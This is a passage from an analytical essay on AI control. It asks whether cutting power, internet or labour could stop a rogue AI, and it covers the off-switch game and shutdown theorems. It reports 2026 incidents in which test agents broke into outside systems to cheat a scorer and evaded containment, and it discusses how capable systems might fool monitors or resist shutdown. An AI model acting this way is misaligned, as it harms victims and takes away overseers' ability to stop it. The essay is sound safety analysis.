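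It would also take many weapons. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them receive more than three quarters of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere has to recover between them. Far fewer would be enough to hit a known set of data centres, but somebody could cut the power to those centres instead, and Vermeer says such local measures would probably be better.

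The pulse might damage power lines and transformers more reliably than it damages shielded computers. It would then work largely as a grid cut, and data centres whose generators survived would keep running while nearby hospitals and water pumps lost power. People would also lose the communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers, seeing warheads explode over their territory, might think a war had started and fire back.

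**Internet shutdown.** A government would cut off the internet to prevent further copying of the AI and to stop existing copies from coordinating. This would not destroy any copies. Vermeer considers three methods, which the government could combine.

The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. The largest, known as Tier 1 providers, form its backbone. If they all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But there is no official list of them, and many are outside the United States. Monitoring systems would also detect the withdrawal and probably start reversing it automatically. A newer security system for these announcements has a few central points that a government could exploit, but not many networks have adopted it.

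The directory that turns website addresses and other names into numbers looks more vulnerable. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Disabling the top of the directory would therefore take twelve cuts, and the US government has some hold over nine of the operators. But many other computers keep copies of the directory's records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. The directory exists mainly because people find numbers hard to remember, so a capable AI could also use the numbers directly.

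The last method is to disconnect the physical lines. More than 1,500 exchange points link networks to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer rules out disconnecting everything, but he thinks that disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. The remaining connections would include satellites, links within countries, and big technology companies' private cables. These might not have enough capacity for a video service, but even a few lines can carry a lot of text.

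Even after a successful shutdown, people would have to hunt down the copies without the internet to help them coordinate.

Vermeer describes two kinds of tool that a government might release against a rogue AI. One, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI from them.

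Both tools would need to be very good at hacking. Vermeer considers this a fair assumption, since people would use them only once a rogue AI with the same skills existed. The harder problem is keeping control of a hunter/killer AI. Its makers may lose control of it too if they give it enough independence to beat an unrestrained opponent, but it may lose if they restrain it. Its advantage is that its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power.

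Vermeer finds the AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they don't exist yet and he calls them highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three is likely to work reliably, and that even using them together might fail. He therefore stresses prevention and plans that countries agree on before a crisis.

His pessimism applies to a hard case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and considered only what one country could do at short notice with worldwide effect. He also assumed that the AI had already spread or was about to, and did not try to establish how likely that was. For a system at three known addresses, the small cut sets in the table are a better guide than his study.

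### The people who keep the machines running

Vermeer's scenario also assumes that the AI can survive without human maintainers. Today's systems can't, because people run the power plants, drive the fuel tankers, replace failed parts and make the chips. If all of them stopped work, every AI system would eventually stop too, however many copies it had made.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, has tried to say when this might change. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

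Even to stay switched on, AIs running on equipment like today's would need robots to maintain the power grid and the buildings. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the same chips. After that they would need to mine quartz, refine it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Cotra points out that if people were still doing the physical work at power plants when they died, even a very able AI might not manage to build the necessary robots in time.

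She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In separate forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she gave it a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026. She gave a 0.5% chance to an unrecoverable loss of control by the same date, meaning that even a highly coordinated effort by the US military could not destroy the AI systems or bring them back under control.

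In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI might become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because their software is poor, and that software is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also a serious problem. A robot hand has nothing like a human hand's sense of touch, and a machine that needs repairs after a week's work is no substitute for a person who can work for decades. He mentions a company whose pavement delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown, but its robots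 still aren't everywhere.

Lee also argues that chip factories depend on things that thousands of workers know about particular machines and that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently general system could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is plausible for chip factories, where automation could be very profitable, but weaker for the thousands of more ordinary products that chip factories and power plants also need. For those products, she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any job.

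In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses the word "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep an industry going without human operators. She believes AI is very close to adequacy in AI research. She expects the industry that makes and powers AI systems to reach it later, because AI must also be in enough workplaces and have enough robots to operate. If she is right, AI systems will still depend on power plant workers for some time after they stop depending on programmers.

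Nobody has counted how many people AI currently needs. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. AI depends heavily on these people as a group, but no particular person has much power to stop it. A technician who refuses to repair a server can be replaced, and a miner in Chile may not know that the copper goes into a data centre. A general refusal to work would stop AI, but millions of people would have to take part.

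Cutting off a supply could also take a long time to stop an AI system. A walkout at a power plant might take effect within hours, but a halt in chip production would leave every existing chip running. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after six and a half years. Dependence on the chip industry therefore limits how long an AI system could last without people, but it does little to help someone who needs to stop the system within a week.

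Cotra herself warns against relying on it. She thinks AI systems could effectively take over the world while they still needed people for important physical tasks, and that they might trick or force some of them into helping. Whether this would work depends partly on how many workers the systems need. Tens of millions of people would be hard to coerce or recruit in secret, but if automation reduced the number to a few thousand, or a few hundred, a small group of willing or frightened helpers could be enough.

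## Does the power to cut a supply help if nobody knows the system is doing harm?

The power to cut a supply prevents harm only if somebody decides to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers while taking a test. OpenAI could have stopped them at any point, but it kept the test running for eight days after the first break-in because it did not know what they were doing.

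### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, were taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability. They had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 8 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had found an unauthorised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

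OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first break-in to Saturday 11 July. Over the weekend the agents spread through several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model the system used.

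OpenAI got its first security alert on 19 July. On 20 July it linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and it announced this the next day. The announcement credited Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

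Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by closing the security holes, rebuilding the affected machines and cancelling stolen credentials. It could not stop the agents, because OpenAI was running them. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began halting the test runs only on 19 July.

Hugging Face knew about the attack but couldn't reach its source. OpenAI could have ended the attack there if it had known about it. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require developers to have a switch, which OpenAI already had.

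Some people at OpenAI did know part of what they needed to know. In late May, about seven weeks before the alert, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day and made repairs, and the tests resumed. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or did not see its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

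Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier that year, and that unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Some of a company's staff can therefore know what a system is doing without the person who could stop it knowing.

### How long developers took to find out

OpenAI took much longer to discover another break-in. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its internal agents was researching medical spending when it broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

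OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The agency checked this inbox once a day, and the inbox often received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The prime minister's office learned of the matter nine days after the email.

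The portal had blocked the agent several times before it got in, yet the agency seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI. By then the power to cut a supply would have been little use, because the agent had broken in during a single early morning in June and stopping it in August could not have undone that.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic must have found out before it announced this, so it took at most about four months to discover what had happened in the earliest test.

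| Case | First known break-in | When the developer knew | Days between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | 8 to the alert, 9 to the connection | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | At most 54 | Information Age |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Tests going back to April | By 30 July | At most about 120 for the earliest test | Anadolu Agency |

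*ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news article from bzh.life, reports a similar incident at Google, whose Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The article doesn't say when Google discovered this, so it doesn't show how long the break-in went unnoticed.

These figures come from a handful of incidents that developers eventually found and made public. Nobody can tell from them how many other incidents have gone unnoticed, and the typical delay could be shorter or longer. But they show that a leading developer can remain unaware of a break-in by its own system for days, and probably for weeks.

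### Finding out whose system it is

Even a victim who notices an attack quickly may not know whom to ask to stop it. Hugging Face thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards, in which case the company hosting that model could have closed the account. It also considered that the attacker might have been running a model with published weights on its own computers, in which case there would have been nobody to call. The attack actually came from a developer's internal test.

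Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, but the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

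*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, and the participants had to recommend a response to the president without knowing for certain who was behind it.

The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly before choosing what to do. Many also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might have spread too widely for any response to work.

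An exercise can't predict what a real government would do, but the difficulty it exposed is general. Cutting off a foreign network might make sense against a foreign attacker, but it would do nothing about agents in an American company's test. During the Hugging Face attack, the most useful response would have been to call OpenAI.

### A stop button that nobody pressed

People may know that something is wrong and still not stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) illustrates this with an accident at Davis station, near Boston, on 27 February 2026. Shortly before five in the morning, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. A marked stop button that anyone could press was beside him, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without using it. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and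 McCluskey died ten days later.

Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* says that about twelve people walked past before someone called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. Perez adds that two riders briefly pulled at the man who had fallen and moved on. Some of the others may not have realised how serious his condition was, and some may not have thought of the button.

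Perez, a law professor who studies how societies stop dangerous machines, found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 AI incidents he analysed. He distinguishes the technical means of stopping a machine, the authority to use them, the evidence that justifies using them, and whose knowledge counts. Anyone present has the means and the authority to stop an escalator, and an ordinary person can usually see the evidence that it should be stopped. OpenAI had the means and the authority to stop its agents in July, but the people in charge lacked the evidence.

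Someone who can cut a supply therefore also needs grounds to do so, and may not act even then. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although they have the necessary controls and instruments and the rules require them to break off and try again.

The same escalator trapped a woman on 31 July. A bystander pressed the emergency stop to help free her, according to Axios (2026), and Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Between the two accidents, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) also tells people to note where the buttons are as they approach. Two accidents aren't enough to prove that the campaign made the difference, but reminders cost little and could plausibly have helped.

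Publicising a switch also increases the number of people who might misuse it. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

The cost of a mistaken stop affects how much evidence someone needs before acting. Let *p* be the probability that a system is doing serious harm, *H* the harm that stopping it would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping it if it turns out to be harmless. On average, stopping does more good than harm when:

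p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose that *H* is 99. If OpenAI can pause a single test with a loss of 1, it should do so once there is more than a 1% chance that the agents are doing this kind of harm. If a power company can stop the agents only by cutting power to a building full of other customers' computers, with a loss of 50, it should wait until the chance is above about 34%. These numbers are invented, but in general a supplier that can't stop the agents without also cutting off others needs stronger evidence than the operator does, and it usually has much less.

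### Could better monitoring close the gap?

One reply is that the July attack exposed a monitoring failure that developers can fix. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought (the working notes it writes before acting) for signs of misconduct. The company used this software on much of its other work but not on this test. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

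That would have been early enough to prevent the break-in. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and a system tuned to one attack may do worse on the next. But the monitoring software was not switched on at the time, so switching it on is still an improvement. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools.

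Some evidence also suggests that monitors can give useful warning before a system does harm. Perez describes a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori of agents that drift from their task one reasonable-looking step at a time. Their monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. How much time that leaves depends on how fast the agent works.

False alarms become a serious problem at scale. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and ten are seriously harmful. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000 would produce about 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1% of them real. Reducing the false alarm rate to one in 100,000 would leave about ten false alarms and nine real ones, few enough for a small team to check.

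OpenAI has also changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. After one of the most severe alerts, they should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Previously, they might have needed proof of danger to stop it. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the worst cases without waiting for a person.

A limit on how long an agent may run, for example, works even if nobody knows what the agent is doing. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator they identified, and that this contributed to a sharp drop in the attack. The limit didn't prevent the attack, partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. A limit short enough to prevent a fast attack would also interrupt useful long tasks.

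Monitoring may also become less reliable as AI systems improve. Perez notes that researchers regard readable chains of thought as fragile evidence that might disappear. He also argues, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, that a more capable system could anticipate which misconduct people would catch and engage only in the kinds they would miss, so fewer warnings might mean that the danger had become harder to see. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Better monitoring could therefore have closed much of the gap in July, but it wouldn't guarantee that the next developer finds out in time.

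Most of these improvements help the operator, because it can read what its agents write and see which tools they use. A power company sees how much electricity a building draws, but an agent planning a school timetable may use as much as one breaking into a hospital's computers. A network provider can see more, such as which addresses the agents contact, but encryption usually hides what they send.

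A supplier will therefore often have to wait for somebody else to tell it that a system is dangerous. An operator that knows about the danger can usually stop the agents itself, faster and with less damage than the supplier could. Cutting the supply is most useful when the operator knows but can't or won't act, or when a victim or government has found out first and correctly identified the site.

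## Can the power to stop an AI system be used to direct it?

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines "in a subservient position, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a mathematical study of machines that can disable their own off switches, opens by quoting him. Turing's remark conflates the power to stop a machine with the power to direct it. Turning off the power stops a machine, but a subservient machine also follows orders while it runs. Someone who controls only the switch needs a way to use it to make the machine follow orders.

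### How much a switch can convey

Engineers have a strict definition of control, which Rudolf Kalman set out around 1960. A system is controllable if someone can choose inputs that move it from any state to any other in finite time.

Some on/off switches come close to this. A thermostat can hold a room near any reasonable temperature just by turning a heater on and off, because the temperature is a single number and the heater moves it in a known direction. But suppose one heater warms two identical rooms. Let T1 and T2 be their temperatures in degrees above the outside air. Each room keeps 90% of its warmth from one hour to the next and gains *u* degrees from the heater:

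next T1 = 0.9 × T1 + u

next T2 = 0.9 × T2 + u

Subtracting one line from the other gives:

next (T1 − T2) = 0.9 × (T1 − T2)

The heater does not affect the difference in temperature between the two rooms. Whoever holds the switch can warm both rooms or let both cool, but if they start at the same temperature, no schedule of switching will make one warmer than the other. The pair of rooms is therefore not controllable in Kalman's sense.

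If one room lost heat faster than the other, someone who knew both rates could change the temperature difference a little by choosing when to turn the heat on and off. So a person can steer a system better with a switch if they know how the system will respond. Cutting an AI agent's power at 2:15 instead of 2:40 may well change what the agent does after it restarts, but nobody at the power company could predict how.

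A supplier that can reduce the supply gradually has somewhat more control than one that can only cut it off. Perez notes that the US Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes in 1893 so that the driver could control a train's speed. The brakes did not let the driver choose the train's route, which depends on the track. A power company that halves a data centre's supply can slow the AI systems there, but this doesn't affect which tasks they work on.

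The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained the problem more generally in the 1950s with his law of requisite variety. Roughly, a regulator needs a different response for each disturbance that requires one. If 1,000 different things can go wrong and each needs its own remedy, someone with only two responses cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 500.

Ashby's law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes. Switching a machine off breaks that assumption, because the machine ends up off whatever it was doing before. Someone with only an off switch can therefore regulate the system very well if they want it to do nothing, but very poorly if they want it to do something in particular.

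In information theory, a choice between two equally likely options conveys one bit. A supplier that decides once an hour whether to leave the power on can therefore send the system at most 24 bits a day, or three characters of plain text. The log that Hugging Face analysed after the July attack held more than 17,000 actions. If each action was a choice among just 16 options, specifying one would take four bits and specifying them all would take more than 68,000. The supplier would need almost eight years to send that many.

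To convey 24 bits a day, the supplier would have to cut the power about half the time. A supplier that cuts it in one hour out of a hundred conveys only about two bits a day.

The supplier could use a code to make its few bits stand for longer instructions. Twenty-four bits are enough to pick one instruction from a list of nearly 17 million. But the system would have to hold the list and follow whichever instruction the supplier picked. Most of the power to direct the system would then belong to whoever wrote the list and built the system to obey it.

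### What a threat needs

People can get around this limit by making a threat that includes a precise instruction, such as "Leave the hospital's computers alone or we will cut your power." Their control of the power only has to give the system a reason to comply.

For the threat to work, the supplier has to be able to see what the system does and has to communicate its condition to the system. The system has to expect that the supplier will probably cut the power if it disobeys and leave the power on if it complies. Finally, a stop has to set back whatever the system is trying to achieve. This doesn't require a fear of death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to explain that a system can't finish a task once it has been stopped.

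Suppose a system's goals give it a value of 10 if it disobeys and keeps running, 6 if it complies and keeps running, and 0 if the supplier stops it. Let *q* be the chance that the supplier notices disobedience and *r* the chance that it then cuts the power, both as the system estimates them. Complying is better when:

6 > (1 − q × r) × 10, or equivalently q × r > 0.4

A supplier that notices half of all violations and punishes 70% of those it notices has a *q* × *r* of only 0.35, so its threat fails. The supplier must also reliably leave the power on when the system complies. If the system expects a 50% chance of a cut even when it complies, complying is worth only 3, and *q* × *r* has to exceed 0.7. If the system loses nothing by being stopped, perhaps because other copies will finish the job, no threat of this kind will work. One of the 700 agents in the July attack, for example, might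 have lost little by being stopped if the other 699 carried on.

A power company usually can't direct an AI system by controlling its electricity, because the company can see how much electricity the system uses but not what the system does. It may have more success threatening to cut off the operator, which can understand a demand and change the system's instructions, if the company can accept the consequences of carrying out the threat.

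Many AI systems are impossible to threaten. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people could shut it down, and it couldn't prevent them from doing so. (Here and below, saying that a system "knows", "wants" or "prefers" something means that it acts as if it did.) People can stop MuZero, but they can't make it play better chess by threatening to shut it down.

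An AI system will respond to a threat of shutdown only if it represents its off switch in some way and prefers to keep running. That preference also gives it a reason to disable the switch if it can, which makes the power to stop it less secure.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a machine that would leave its off switch alone without being threatened. Their model has two players, a person and a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for the person. The robot is considering one action, and only the person knows how good it would be for her.

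The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot waits and the person judges correctly, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting her keep control of the switch.

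People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she will stop some good actions and allow some bad ones:

value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This is better than the robot switching itself off as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes, and its alternative to waiting is more dangerous:

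| What the robot believes about the action | Act at once | Wait for the person | Waiting is best while |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, −20 with probability 0.4 | −2 | 6 − 14e | e is below 43% |
| +10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 | 7 | 9 − 11e | e is below 18% |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 10 − 10e | e is 0, when it ties with acting |

In the bottom row, the robot is certain of its goal and gains nothing from asking. Even a 1% chance that the person will wrongly stop it gives it a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any robot that is sure what the person wants has a reason to bypass her unless she always chooses correctly. Bypassing the person may be right in some cases. They say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

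The robot must therefore be uncertain about what the person wants, and her choices must be a good guide to it. The paper derives a formula for the case in which the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve:

advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the average value the robot expects from the action, and σ² measures its uncertainty about that value. The letter *s* stands for how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and *c* for the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she decides by coin toss, *s* is zero and the robot can only lose by waiting. The paper compares such a stop to a lightning strike.

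Many power cuts, like lightning, have nothing to do with whether the AI system's next action is a good one. A utility may disconnect a building over an unpaid bill or to repair a cable. A robot with the beliefs in the middle row would get 3.5 from letting a coin toss decide whether it acts and 7 from acting at once. It would let an informed person stop it but would have a reason to avoid the utility's power cut, perhaps by moving its work to another building.

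The person in the game does have some power to direct. If an agent submitted 17,000 actions for approval, she could return up to 17,000 bits, each in time to affect what happened next. The agent could also learn from her refusals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who sends a yes-or-no shutdown instruction and also sends examples of the choices she would make. But all of this depends on developers having built the system to ask, wait and learn, and owning the switch doesn't by itself give a supplier such a system.

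### When the person knows less than the machine

The person in the original game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that even a helpful system may do best by sometimes acting without giving a perfectly rational person the chance to switch it off.

In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the program it has obtained is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the program has these values:

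| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff of this policy is 1. They can raise it to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, since a mistake there does little harm, and waits only when the code is modern. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0.

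Garber and colleagues also show that if the person knows nothing the system doesn't already know, the two can do as well as possible without the system ever waiting for her. A power company that sees only a building's electricity use is close to this position. Giving the person more information sometimes leads the best system to defer less, so better monitoring doesn't always make a system more likely to wait.

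Other assumptions can fail too. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a system might not value learning, or might value it but doubt that it would learn what people prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

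Developers could make a system more willing to wait by making it less certain about its goals. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty will keep asking and become too inefficient to be useful.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The robot in the off-switch game leaves its switch alone because its goal is whatever the person wants. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers agents with almost any goal. The task he calls the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest this is hard.

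According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will try to get it pressed. Suppose the chance that someone presses the button is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent the press and 90% if the agent tries to cause it. For an agent that values running at 10 and shutdown at 0, the expected value is 5 for leaving the button alone, 9 for preventing the press and 1 for causing it. For an agent with the two values swapped, causing the press is the best option.

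The theorem requires only modest conditions. The agent must think at least one step ahead, prefer better chances of better outcomes, and have consistent preferences that don't depend on what other options are available. It must also be indifferent to swapping one prospect for another that is equally good. The most questionable condition is that the agent judges interference with the button only by its results.

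The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows why it is hard to make such an agent useful. Imagine an agent that discovers zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs, it can be indifferent about at most six, so it has a preference about at least 30.

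This assumes that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes, so that any two it doesn't rank are exactly equal to it.

The Third Theorem concerns patience. A reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts in the second hour than 50 in the first. Once it has found 50 in the first hour, it is indifferent between shutting down immediately and spending the second hour idle before shutting down. So it prefers finding nothing in the first hour and 101 facts in the second to finding 50 and then shutting down. It would give up 50 facts to delay the shutdown, and a more patient agent would give up more.

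An agent that will sacrifice 50 facts to keep running might make the same sacrifice to satisfy a supplier that could shut it down. But if the agent could copy itself to another company's computers by sacrificing only 20 facts, a demand for 50 gives it a reason to leave. The supplier can't extract more than the agent would have to sacrifice to escape.

Developers could train agents to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would give enough assurance, because an agent could hide what it was doing, mislead people, build a decoy button or get other agents to help. Training against each of these methods might teach the agent to avoid only those methods, rather than interference in general. The aversion might also be too weak to stop an agent that had an unusually good opportunity to interfere.

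### Agents that ignore threats, and agents that honour requests

Thornley has also explored agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs, but still prefer better results among runs of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave this way in simple grid games, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to prolong the game. The agents learned to perform almost as well as possible for each game length while showing little preference between lengths.

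Thorstad objects that this can make an agent much less useful. If pressing the button would let an agent collect a thousand more coins, the trained agent would still choose the short game about half the time. He compares the agent to a person who doesn't pay his taxes because he would rather keep his money whether or not he is jailed. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

An agent of this kind would treat a supplier's threat the same way. It would disobey, because it would achieve more in the time it has by disobeying, whether or not the power goes off. It also wouldn't resist being stopped. This kind of solution to the shutdown problem ensures that people can stop the agent by removing the preference that a threat relies on, so anyone who wants to direct the agent has to use its instructions or training instead.

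Thorstad also questions how much Thornley's theorems prove about catastrophic risk. He compares the agent to a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change what an agent expects. Suppose it expects continuing to be worth +10, but with a 1 in 1,000 chance of −1,000. The average is about +9, so it prefers to continue. If an urgent request raises its estimate of that chance to 1 in 20, the average falls to about −40, and it prefers to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to interfering with the button after someone has asked it to shut down, which would violate the most questionable of Thornley's conditions.

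This reply works well for agents that already give people's wishes some weight, but it provides little reassurance about agents that don't. It also works better for a request that comes with reasons than for an unexplained power cut. Some models have acted against shutdown in tests, although Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to support broad conclusions.

A shutdown request can help only if somebody makes it, and Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study a standard that accounts for this. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises the standard as requiring that the system always shuts down on request, that shutting down is never harmful, and that the system makes sure someone issues the request whenever carrying on would do more harm than good. OpenAI's agents fell far short of the last condition in July.

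### A system that wants to shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers making shutdown an AI system's main goal. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have discussed a similar idea. In one version, the system tries to shut itself down and does useful work only if it fails. In the other, shutdown is its only goal, and people promise to shut it down if it does an assigned task reasonably well.

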